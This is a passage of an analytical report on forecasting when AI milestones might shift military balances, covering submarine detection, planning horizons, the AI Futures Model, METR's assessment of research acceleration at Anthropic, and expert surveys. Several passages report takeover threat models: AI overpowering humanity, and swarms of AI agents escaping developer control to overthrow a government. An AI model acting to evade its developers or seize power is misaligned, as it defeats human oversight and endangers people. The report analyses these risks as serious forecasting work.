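Jason Pruet and three colleagues at OpenAI interviewed senior national security figures for *AI and International Security*, the February 2026 paper whose game-theoretic argument about preventive attack was discussed earlier. Many of those interviewed thought adoption mattered more than the technology itself. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared the armed forces to a guest at a feast with their jaw wired shut.

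Pruet and his colleagues describe three ways AI could change relations between states. It could change how well states project force and deter attack, above all by speeding up military science. It could change which resources make a state powerful, if computing capacity became one of them. And it could change how well states understand their rivals. For instance, an AI in a data centre might rediscover a secret of weapons physics without any espionage. Because these changes depend on different AI capabilities, one could happen years before the others.

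Which milestone is useful then depends on how AI improves as developers add computing power. The paper distinguishes three cases but doesn't itself match them to milestones.

If AI progress is gradual, any milestone is somewhat arbitrary. Forecasters would do better to track how much useful AI each state can run and how quickly that state can put it to military use. Pruet and colleagues suggest two measures. National Inference Compute is the rate at which a country can produce AI output of a given quality. Compute Mobilization Latency is the time from a government's decision to use computing for a national purpose until the capacity is running.

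A general milestone such as superintelligence makes more sense if progress is abrupt, meaning that capabilities jump at some amount of computing power, because a small lead in reaching the milestone could then be decisive. A forecaster who knew that amount could estimate the date of the jump from trends in chips and investment, but nobody knows it.

In the paper's third case, AI is "spiky", with extraordinary abilities in a few narrow areas, such as cybersecurity. Spiky progress favours a separate milestone and lag for each ability that matters. Forecasts based on a single date for AGI would miss military effects that came before it, and might wrongly predict others that still depended on one of AI's weak areas.

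### Finding submarines

Missile submarines show what a narrow milestone might look like. Three NATO countries and Russia rely on them for nuclear deterrence because they are so hard to find. Pruet and his colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast. If research runs k times as fast from 2030, then in year t it has reached the level once expected in year

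Y = 2030 + k(t − 2030)

With k = 10, sensing in 2040 would be at the level once expected in 2130. The last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have made its first deployment by then, and its service life would end around 2080. Sensing would reach the level planners had expected for 2080 by 2035. If AI only doubled the pace, sensing would reach that level in 2055.

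The paper describes one way this might happen. Superconductors are extremely sensitive to the small magnetic disturbances that metal hulls cause, but they must be kept very cold, which makes them awkward to use at sea. Researchers are using AI to look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, but have not yet had a confirmed breakthrough. Others are using it to separate faint magnetic signals from noise and to combine different kinds of signal. An AI could be very good at these tasks but very bad at diplomacy, law or planning a military campaign.

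Such leaps have some precedent in narrow fields. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) considers what an analyst ten or fifteen years ago would have predicted from the trends of the time. On those trends, predictions of protein structure would not have matched the accuracy of the AI system AlphaFold until the 2070s. Discovering the nearly 400,000 new stable inorganic materials that AI helped to find would have taken 160 years, at about 2,500 a year. These advances came from specialised systems, long before anyone could plausibly claim that AI had reached strict AGI.

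Generous and his colleagues attribute part of the coming change to cost. By their figures, a team of half a dozen experts might produce one promising idea for breaking a code each year, for perhaps a million dollars. AI could generate and test a thousand new algorithms for a few hundred dollars. At $300 per thousand, each algorithm would be worth trying even if its chance of success were about one three-millionth that of the team's idea. They say the approach also suits the search for new ways to identify undersea vehicles. But it works only where answers are cheap to check, and a new submarine detector would eventually have to be tested at sea, which is expensive.

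Faster research also doesn't guarantee that a state could find every submarine. A compact object's magnetic field weakens roughly with the cube of distance, so detecting a submarine from ten times as far away takes a sensor about a thousand times as sensitive. The sea and the Earth's magnetic field add noise. Even with a good enough sensor, a state would have to mass-produce it, spread the sensors across an ocean, track every submarine at once and be able to attack them all. The last few of these steps depend more on shipyards and navies than on any AI milestone. The example therefore supports conditioning on a narrow ability, but it gives no reason to expect the military balance to shift soon after that ability arrives.

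### A trap at move six

The paper's other mechanism concerns the effective planning horizon, which Pruet and colleagues define as the number of successive decisions whose consequences a system can reliably work out, given limited time and computing power and noisy information. Some situations contain traps, moves that look attractive until the planner looks far enough ahead. The paper mentions reorganised supply lines as a classic case.

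Suppose an army supplies its front through three small depots, which are worth 1 point per move. The enemy withdraws from a large port nearby. If the army closes its depots and brings everything through the port, it gains 3 points per move for five moves. But the enemy has kept hidden missiles in range, and on move six it destroys the port. That costs the army 30 points, and it gets no supplies on the next two moves. (All these numbers are invented.)

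| Moves the planner can see | Value of the port | Value of the depots | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 4 | Port |
| 5 | 15 | 5 | Port |
| 6 | −15 | 6 | Depots |
| 8 | −15 | 8 | Depots |

The planner that is reliable to four moves falls into the trap, and the one that is reliable to eight avoids it. Improving the weaker planner to five moves would not change its choice, but improving it to six would save the army. A state with the eight-move planner could also set such traps for a rival with the four-move planner, but the same trap would not work on a rival whose planner was also reliable to eight.

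A small improvement in how accurately a planner predicts each move can greatly increase how many moves ahead it can predict reliably. If a planner predicts each move correctly with probability q = 0.85 and its errors are independent, it has at least an even chance of getting a whole sequence right for up to four moves, since 0.85⁴ is 0.52 and 0.85⁵ is 0.44. At q = 0.92 the limit is eight moves, though the two planners would look quite similar on a test of single decisions.

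Whether this changes a war suddenly depends on how the traps' depths are distributed. If the harm from most serious traps appears at about move six, seeing past that depth changes a great deal at once. If the depths are spread evenly from three moves to twelve, each extra move of foresight exposes another tenth of the traps, and the advantage grows steadily. Pruet and his colleagues expect jumps but offer no data on how deep real military traps are. Weisiger's point about unpredictable enemies also applies, because an opponent who chooses at random lowers q for everyone.

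### The point of no return

Both mechanisms leave open whether the most useful date is when AI gains an ability or when it becomes too late to respond. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *The date of AI Takeover* (2020) that people who want to reduce the risk from AI should forecast the "point of no return", when they lose most of their ability to reduce it. This could come years before an AI takes control. For instance, it might already be too late if a superhuman AI were still confined to a laboratory, but nobody knew how to make it safe and other developers were about to build their own.

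In a second essay that year, *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo discussed economic growth, which many forecasters used to define transformative AI. Advances in AI would cause both growth and the point of no return, but possibly through different abilities and after different lags. Anyone who expects the two to happen at about the same time has to show both that the abilities are closely related and that the lags are similar.

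Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AI's political or military effects might come before its economic ones. The skills that win wars might be easier for AI to learn than the skills that speed up a whole economy. Cost might also matter less. To replace workers across the economy, AI has to be cheaper than they are, but a political faction could afford a single brilliant AI adviser that cost a million dollars a day. Factories and new products also take years to build, whereas Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Kokotajlo adds that Europeans ruled most of the Americas by 1700, about 150 years before world economic growth sped up, though he warns against relying heavily on the analogy.

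In a contest between states, the equivalent would be the last date on which a threatened state could start a response and still finish in time:

point of no return = outcome date − shortest effective response time

Generous and his colleagues give two examples of how long responses take. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine formally began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031, and even modest changes to nuclear warheads typically take a decade. If a rival will be able to track submarines in 2040 and the best response takes eleven years, the point of no return is 2029. That is a year before the acceleration starts in the scenario of tenfold faster research. If the threatened state could instead deploy enough mobile missiles in five years, it would have until 2035. AI might also shorten its response time.

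This date is more useful to a defence planner than the date of AGI, because it indicates when to act. It works badly as a milestone for conditional forecasts, because a forecaster must already know the outcome date to calculate it, and nobody would notice it passing. Kokotajlo also allows that influence over the future may decline over several years, or may already have begun to decline, in which case there is no single date.

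### Do capabilities rise together?

All these arguments assume that the important abilities could arrive at different times. But AI systems that get better at one thing have usually got better at most others, as even Pruet and his colleagues say. Marked improvements in mathematics, coding and writing have tended to come at the same time. If that continues, the group that reaches one threshold first will be first to reach many, and a general milestone might predict the narrow ones well enough.

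There is strong statistical evidence that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 configurations of leading models (one model at one effort setting) that had scores on all twelve benchmarks in a set. He used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying scores that would explain why benchmark scores rise and fall together. The strongest factor accounted for 74.5 percent of the variation that the benchmarks had in common. Zhu then hid each of four tests of professional or multi-step work in turn and predicted models' scores on it from the other eleven tests. A model's average score on those eleven explained 77 percent of the differences between models on the hidden test. Using three factors instead of the average raised this only to 81 percent, and with some prediction methods the three factors did worse.

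Other researchers find much the same. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 75 percent of the variance in 156 language models' scores on ten benchmarks. Even tests of AI's grasp of the physical world fit the pattern. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) reports that the main dimension of twelve such tests had a correlation of 0.95 with general capability, and that general capability accounted for roughly half of the agreement between individual tests.

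Models remain somewhat specialised. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) found that a single score predicts benchmark results well, but it also cites an analysis with a second dimension, which distinguishes models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that the share of variance due to one general factor fell from 92 percent among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64 percent among those released after reasoning models arrived. The later group contained only four models, so this is weak evidence of a trend.

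Newer models are better at nearly everything, and this shared time trend explains part of the correlation. When Zhu adjusted for release date, the strongest factor's share fell to 59.6 percent, although the uncertainty range included no fall at all. The trend helps forecast when an ability will arrive, as long as its causes persist. It is less useful for comparing two states' models from the same month, and the military balance depends on that comparison.

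But even a perfect correlation wouldn't make AGI the right milestone. Suppose general ability rises by 10 points a year and completely determines every narrow ability. If dangerous cyber skill appears at 50 points and dangerous undersea research at 90, they arrive four years apart. An index of general ability would predict both dates if forecasters knew the two thresholds. AGI, a single point on that index, might come before both, between them or after both. The correlation evidence therefore supports tracking general progress, but it doesn't show where on the scale each military effect begins.

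The evidence also comes from general-purpose models taking tests that companies and academics find convenient. AlphaFold would fail nearly all of those tests, so these studies leave out the specialised systems behind the leaps in protein structure and materials. None of the tests measures the ability to detect submarines or sustain a supply campaign for months. The general view is most convincing for abilities that general-purpose models supply directly, such as hacking and staff planning, and much less so for military science that depends on specialised models and physical experiments.

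Researchers could settle the matter with a method based on Zhu's. They would give a large set of models the usual benchmarks and a test of military planning that included traps of known depth. After adjusting every score for release date, they would check whether the planning test formed a separate factor. They would then hide the planning scores and see how well a general index predicted them. Military tests of this kind exist, but the comparison needs scores for dozens of models on the same test.

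A forecaster would need two further kinds of evidence. The first is the order in which successive models cross fixed thresholds. If dangerous cyber skill always appeared at about the same general score, the general index would be a good guide to it. The second is performance in realistic exercises. Suppose two staffs used models with equal general scores, but one model could reliably plan four moves ahead and the other eight. If the staff with the eight-move model kept winning, planning depth would be the better milestone. If the two staffs did equally well, and both lost to staffs whose models had higher general scores, the simpler general measure would be enough.

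## Models and scenarios built on automated AI research

The ability to do AI research is narrow, but it might lead to most other abilities. An AI that had it could build a more capable successor without knowing anything about submarines or supply lines, and that successor could build another one sooner. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi expects that a company with an AI that can take over its research will soon have one that can do nearly everything better than people.

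Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, predicts that the AI systems at the end of this feedback loop could very quickly develop novel weapons and easily overpower humanity, as quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Her prediction concerns a conflict between AI and people, but a state that controlled such systems might use the same weapons against a rival.

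AI research suits a feedback loop because most of its experiments run on computers. New weapons also need physical tests, factories and trained crews. For a weapon that requires superintelligence, the lag from automated AI research has two parts:

lag = time from automated AI research to superintelligence + time from superintelligence to weapons in service

Models of AI research estimate only the first part. For anything other than software, the second part depends on claims about industry that these models can't test, such as Aschenbrenner's about robot factories.

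### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a research group that Daniel Kokotajlo directs, published a model of the first part in December 2025. The model simulates in three stages how AI speeds up the software side of AI research.

The first stage covers coding and ends with the automated coder. Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues start from METR's time horizons, which measure the longest programming tasks AI can do reliably by the time a skilled person needs for them. They extend the trend to the horizon at which they guess a company could do without its programmers. They then allow for slower growth in computing power and staff, which delays the date, and for AI's help with research, which brings it forward. They also expect each doubling of the horizon to be easier than the last, because an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. In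 Kokotajlo's version of the model, replacing this assumption with steady exponential growth moves the automated coder from 2029 to 2034.

The second stage covers research judgement, or "research taste", which means choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Faster coding helps only up to a point, because experiments also use scarce computing power. The stage ends with a "superhuman AI researcher", the project's version of automated AI research. Its judgement matches that of the best human researcher, and it makes human researchers unnecessary.

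In the third stage AI improves itself. Better AI has better judgement, so each experiment teaches it more, but the easy discoveries run out. Let S be the efficiency of AI software (how much capability a company gets from a given amount of computing power), T research taste, and X the rate at which the company gets experiments done. In the model,

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × T × X

where a larger β means that progress gets harder faster. Suppose that each doubling of S multiplies T by 2^m. If X stays constant, each doubling of T takes b times as long as the one before, with

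b = 2^(β/m − 1)

Lifland's median values are β = 0.315 and m = 0.248, which give b = 1.2. At that value, progress from better judgement alone would keep slowing, although extra computing power could still bring AI to superintelligence. In the group's earlier model, b was about 0.7, so progress would keep speeding up. If the first doubling takes six months (an invented figure), five doublings take 17 months at b = 0.7 and 45 months at b = 1.2. Lifland is so unsure of the inputs that b falls below 1 in 38 percent of his simulations.

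Only some of the inputs are measured. METR measures time horizons, and there are historical data on computing power and on how quickly AI has passed through the human range at various tasks. The modellers describe the rest as intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo asks whether a horizon of one month would be enough for an automated coder, or whether it would take 100 years. The modellers' 90 percent range for the pace of research with unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201 times the normal pace. They checked their assumption about how much researchers differ in taste against a survey with twelve responses.

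### From AI research to everything else

The model has three further milestones.

| Milestone | The project's definition |
|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceeds the company's best human researcher by twice the margin between that person and the median researcher |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | Exceeds the best humans by twice the margin between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

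The last two cover far more than AI research, but the model derives their dates from ability at AI research. The modellers call this translation very rough, and any military use of the model depends on it. An AI that was excellent at designing training runs might be mediocre at designing torpedoes, because it would have less data and much slower feedback for that work.

Even a perfect translation would not show when a weapon would be ready. The project's test for expert-dominating AI is whether it could automate 95 percent of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. Some weapons design can be done remotely, but shipyard welding and test flying can't. One sceptical reader asked the forecasters whether they expected AI to match expert mechanical engineers within about three years, including at designing assemblies with hundreds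 of moving parts. Their definition of expert-dominating AI requires this ability, so a military forecaster who uses their date is also assuming that AI will have it by then.

### When the gap matters

With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a median arrival date of late 2030 for the automated coder. He moved the median to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes he hadn't found and for a possible shortage of training data. He gave a 10 percent chance of an automated coder by mid-2027 and a 90 percent chance by 2085.

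He gave a 30 percent chance that superintelligence would follow within a year of the automated coder, and 60 percent within three years. These estimates were higher than the model's 26 and 43 percent, mainly because the model leaves out automated chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

The choice of milestone matters more when the gap between an automated coder and superintelligence is longer. Suppose an automated coder arrives in 2032 and a planner allows two years from her chosen milestone to a new weapon. If superintelligence follows six months after the coder, her choice of milestone shifts the weapon's date by only six months, which is less than her uncertainty about that date. If superintelligence arrives in 2045, she gets 2034 counting from the coder and 2047 counting from superintelligence. Lifland's forecast gave substantial weight to both short and long gaps, so a planner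 who adopted it couldn't treat the two milestones as interchangeable.

The gap may also depend on when the automated coder arrives. In the model, an earlier arrival tends to mean a shorter gap, because some of the same inputs speed up progress both before and after it. Kokotajlo isn't sure this is right, because if the automated coder arrives late, companies will have accumulated vast amounts of computing power by then, and the gap could be extremely short.

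### The *AI 2027* scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within 2027. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the group wanted the scenario to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be, and that its overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

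The scenario's main rivals are a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese one, DeepCent, which is about six months behind. Early in 2027 China steals OpenBrain's best model, the United States responds with cyber attacks on DeepCent, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. OpenBrain gets a superhuman coder only after these events. Later that year, before the superhuman AI researcher arrives, American officials draw up plans for possible strikes on Chinese data centres. All of this happens before superintelligence, as in the arguments for preventive attack, so the weapons that superintelligence might invent play no part in it.

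In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had been about 65 percent as fast as the AI 2027 scenario predicted. That pace would put the transition from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July they thought the pace was closer to 75 percent.

This average hid a large miss. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the group's own estimate, AI's boost to research had reached only 17 percent of what the scenario predicted. Benchmark scores and data centre construction had raised the average. Someone on the group's side replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue is good evidence that AI is useful, but the feedback loop depends on the boost to research, so the research shortfall matters more than the revenue for a forecast built on automated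 AI research.

### Two revisions in 2026

In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's to mid-2030. Coding agents had improved faster than they expected, and annualized sales of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had reached $2.5 billion.

The August revision changed the method more than the dates. The group now gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. In the simplest version, the uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals, so the wait for an automated coder is

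wait = d × log₂[(U* − 1) / (U − 1)]

where U is the uplift today, U* the uplift at which an automated coder arrives and d the doubling time. Kokotajlo's estimates were U = 2, U* = 20 and d = 5 months. The wait comes to 21 months, which means an automated coder in the spring of 2028.

This method avoids guessing what a 100-year time horizon means, but nobody knows U very well. A METR experiment found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which is probably an underestimate because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at about 4. The wait is 33 months if U is 1.2 and 13 months if U is 4.

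The group also accounted for the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from better software. This made a very fast transition to superintelligence less likely, so the expected gap between milestones grew slightly, even though the group now expected the first milestone sooner.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Until late 2026, most evidence about automated research came from AI companies. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and questionable framing, when earlier METR research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

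Anthropic also has a formal threshold, the point at which AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). In August the company said it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold. It then let four METR researchers spend eleven weeks interviewing staff and examining internal test scores, including those of unreleased models.

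METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, gave a best estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores gave a figure of 1.9. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Applied to the 1.9 figure, that share implies AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

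The estimate is fragile. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. It also covers only well-defined tasks, which are the easiest to score and perhaps the easiest to improve. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details could show other developers how to go faster, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

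Anthropic's staff reported a much larger gain. In informal polls, users of the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, and even if the figure were accurate, it could be consistent with progress only doubling. Thomas Kwa points out that when other work is a strict bottleneck, it limits what faster coding can achieve. If half of a team's time goes on such work, even instantaneous coding can only double its output. At Anthropic, people still direct the research and use AI mainly as an assistant, so human judgement may be part of that bottleneck.

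METR saw no obstacle that would stop further acceleration over the next twelve months, though it had little confidence in this conclusion. OpenAI also claims "strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

Anthropic soon changed its position on the threshold. METR, in its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), thought it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. On 9 November Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold for doubled progress. The next day it told investors that it had met that threshold, a claim that Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) shows was based on what it expected from future models. A military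 forecast conditioned on "AI doubles the pace of research" would be hard to score, because even Anthropic dates the event partly by prediction.

### The November forecasts

The METR findings brought the forecasts for automated AI research forward by years. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland's previous median was about 2030. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They calculate that AI's contribution to the pace of research, the area where *AI 2027* had looked weakest, is five months ahead of that scenario.

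The group tried several methods. Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gives mid to late 2027, and extending Anthropic's own graph of the share of its research automated by AI gives late 2027. Self-reported productivity gains point to mid-2028. When the group kept only the runs of the AI Futures Model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027.

That last date deserves the least trust. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a large speed-up by November. Either something unlikely happened, or METR's estimate is too high, or the model is wrong in a way that could also affect its later stages. The group suspects the model is wrong but hasn't settled on an explanation. The estimate also surprised Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this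 year, as thezvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, and worries that some people are now overreacting. In an exponential process, small errors in the rate of acceleration can produce large errors in the date. He also thinks forecasters should separate the arrival of an AI system from its first impact on the physical world. The delay between the two is the part of the lag that matters most for weapons.

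The condition about deliberate slowdowns is already in doubt. Dima (2026) reported in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru AI* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made an announcement about safety work at the end of November. Each new model would get six extra weeks of it before large-scale training, at least until January. Anthropic estimated its lead over the main Chinese developers at six to twelve months.

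If China goes through the same stages at the same speed, that lead means it reaches superintelligence six to twelve months after the United States, however long the stages take. But a longer gap between automated AI research and superintelligence gives China more time to respond. If the gap is three years, China will have had its own automated research for at least two years before the United States reaches superintelligence, and can use it to hide its submarines better or harden its command systems. If the gap is four months, the United States will have superintelligence before China has automated its research.

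Theft could remove the lead. Lifland and his colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe, and perhaps the model itself. The two countries would then start the final stage at almost the same time, and the one with more computing power to run the system might finish first.

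## Survey dates and the military dates they imply

Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but they are a handful of people at one organisation. Planners who want a date with wider support can use surveys of AI researchers, expert panels or forecasting websites. Their median dates for AGI, or something close to it, range from 2028 to 2116. Adding the same lag to each date to get a military forecast gives results up to 88 years apart, and much of that range has little to do with how fast anyone expects AI to improve.

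### One survey, two dates

The largest survey comes from the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 results, from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Some answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others answered one about "full automation of labor", the point at which people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both milestones concern what is feasible, whether or not employers have adopted it.

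| Milestone | 10 percent chance by | 50 percent chance by | 50 percent date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Full automation of labour | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

These answers are inconsistent. An occupation is a set of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. Full automation of labour should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, yet the researchers put it 69 years later. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent had to reconcile the two dates. Perhaps respondents thought of coding and translation when asked about "every task", but of surgeons and judges when asked about "any occupation". A forecaster who quotes either date as the year researchers expect AGI is choosing a survey question's wording more than a definition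 of AGI.

Survey dates also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asked some participants for the probability that AI would reach the milestone by a given year, and others for the year by which that probability would reach a given level. The two forms produced very different dates, although someone with settled beliefs would give consistent answers to both.

The dates also change a lot between surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that between 2022 and 2023 the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, and the median for full automation moved 48 years earlier. AI Impacts published a further survey in September 2026, with a headline date of 2042. A planner who always added three years to the headline date would have moved her military forecast from 2063 to 2050 and then to 2045, with no new information about armies.

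### What the panel and the website defined

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records on earlier questions. In April and May 2026, it asked them about an AGI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It published the answers that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such an AGI existed. Assuming they would agree by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

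The word "every" makes this definition demanding. Suppose that in each of 20 occupations AI has a 90 percent chance of reaching the required level by 2040. The chance that it reaches that level in all 20 is 12 percent (0.9²⁰) if the occupations are independent, and 90 percent if they are perfectly correlated. AGI arrives only when AI reaches the required level in the last occupation, which may be one that no army needs, whereas a military outcome that can come about in several ways needs only one of them to succeed.

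The panel's question is also about what other panelists will agree on, which makes it easy to misread. A panelist who is sure that 30 percent of her colleagues will describe progress as rapid is not giving rapid progress a 30 percent chance. If a majority has to agree, she is giving it no chance. Readers found an error involving this sort of framing in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presented the panel's first results, and the institute corrected it.

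The experts also disagree about the 2050 date. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed the experts' forecasts on all of the panel's early questions and found that about half the variation came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. A planner who uses only the median ignores both the uncertainty and the disagreement.

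Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, has two AGI questions. The easier one concerns a "weakly general" system, which has to pass a conversation test, a test of reading pronouns in context and a school mathematics exam, and succeed at an old video game. The harder one requires a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to identify the machine, high scores on expert exams and programming problems, and enough robotic skill to assemble a model car from instructions. On 26 July 2026 the site showed August 2028 for the first question, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the second, from about 1,900, so the change of definition accounts for about four years.

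Metaculus's harder question has a date 18 years earlier than the panel's, and the definitions don't explain the gap. The Metaculus question includes robotics, which the panel's definition leaves out, and that alone should make its date later. But it uses a fixed list of tests, which is easier to pass than a comparison with strong professionals in every desk job, and developers can train for the tests. The two forecasts also come from different groups of people.

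### The same definition with different people

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran a forecasting survey around the start of 2025, and Epoch AI analysed the results a year later. The survey's 421 participants used nearly the same definition of high-level machine intelligence as AI Impacts. Half of them expected it by 2030 and 90 percent by 2040. Their median was 17 years earlier than that of the published researchers AI Impacts surveyed.

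The AI Digest's participants answered more than a year after the AI Impacts survey, so AI progress since then may explain some of the gap, but selection probably explains more. The AI Digest recruited most of its participants through its newsletter and its posts on X. Of the 73 percent with professional or academic experience in AI, four out of five had five years or less. Three-quarters of all participants gave more than a 10 percent chance that such an AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

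Their record for 2025 gives some reason to take them seriously. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right on a test of machine-learning research and on a set of very hard mathematics problems. They were too cautious about Cybench, a set of professional hacking challenges, where they predicted a score of 62 percent and the best AI scored 82. They also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, and the total was $30.4 billion. The Cybench result matters most for military forecasters, because even a group that expected very fast progress underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking.

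Forecasters' records on AI benchmarks don't show whose AGI date is right. Participants who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast benchmark results about as well as those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that two people can expect identical scores and disagree about how much the scores mean. A good record on benchmarks is therefore little reason to put more trust in a forecaster's AGI date, and even less reason to put more trust in their forecasts about war.

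### The dates of November 2026

*‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), published on 19 November 2026 by the American defence news site Defense One, gave a much earlier date. Croxton wrote that experts think superintelligence may arrive as soon as 2027, because AI is speeding up research and could set off a runaway loop.

Several forecasters had made this argument earlier in the month, after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, a series of lectures, expects much faster gains within a year or two. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and led safety at the US government's main AI agency until this year. thezvi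 would be surprised, though not shocked, if developers did nothing to slow down and still had nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028. But Mother Jones reports that even most people who fear an AI takeover think the extreme risks are a few years away rather than a few months.

"May arrive as soon as 2027" and "2047" can be consistent forecasts, because the first describes the early end of a range and the second its middle. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 already gave high-level machine intelligence a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2027, while their median was 2047. The news in November was that Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher had come forward by about three years.

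The Metaculus forecasts were made in July and the panel's in the spring, before METR's November assessment. If the panel reacted to it as strongly as Lifland did, its date would move to 2047, still two decades after his. Most of that gap must come from differences between the milestones and from disagreement about AI.

A military forecaster who borrows the November dates also has to check which outcome they refer to. Christiano fears that a swarm of AI agents outside human control could try to overthrow a government as early as next year, and might succeed. He expects AI to have advantages over people in hacking, persuasion, drones and new weapons. A government that controlled such agents could use the same advantages against another government, but the timing might be different. An army's agents would need a budget from the legislature and a place in the chain of command, while agents in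 revolt would need to act without their developers stopping them.

### Questions about war

Forecasters have answered many questions about great-power conflict, but few of those questions start from an AI milestone. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* lists questions for Metaculus's professional forecasters. They include whether the United States or China will have put a neural network into its nuclear command systems before 2028, whether an incident between their forces will cause a military casualty by then, and whether China will test a nuclear weapon. All of these have calendar deadlines, none is conditional on an AI milestone, and they concern particular events rather than which side would win. The question about nuclear command allows for evidence that emerges as late as 2038, presumably because governments keep such systems secret.

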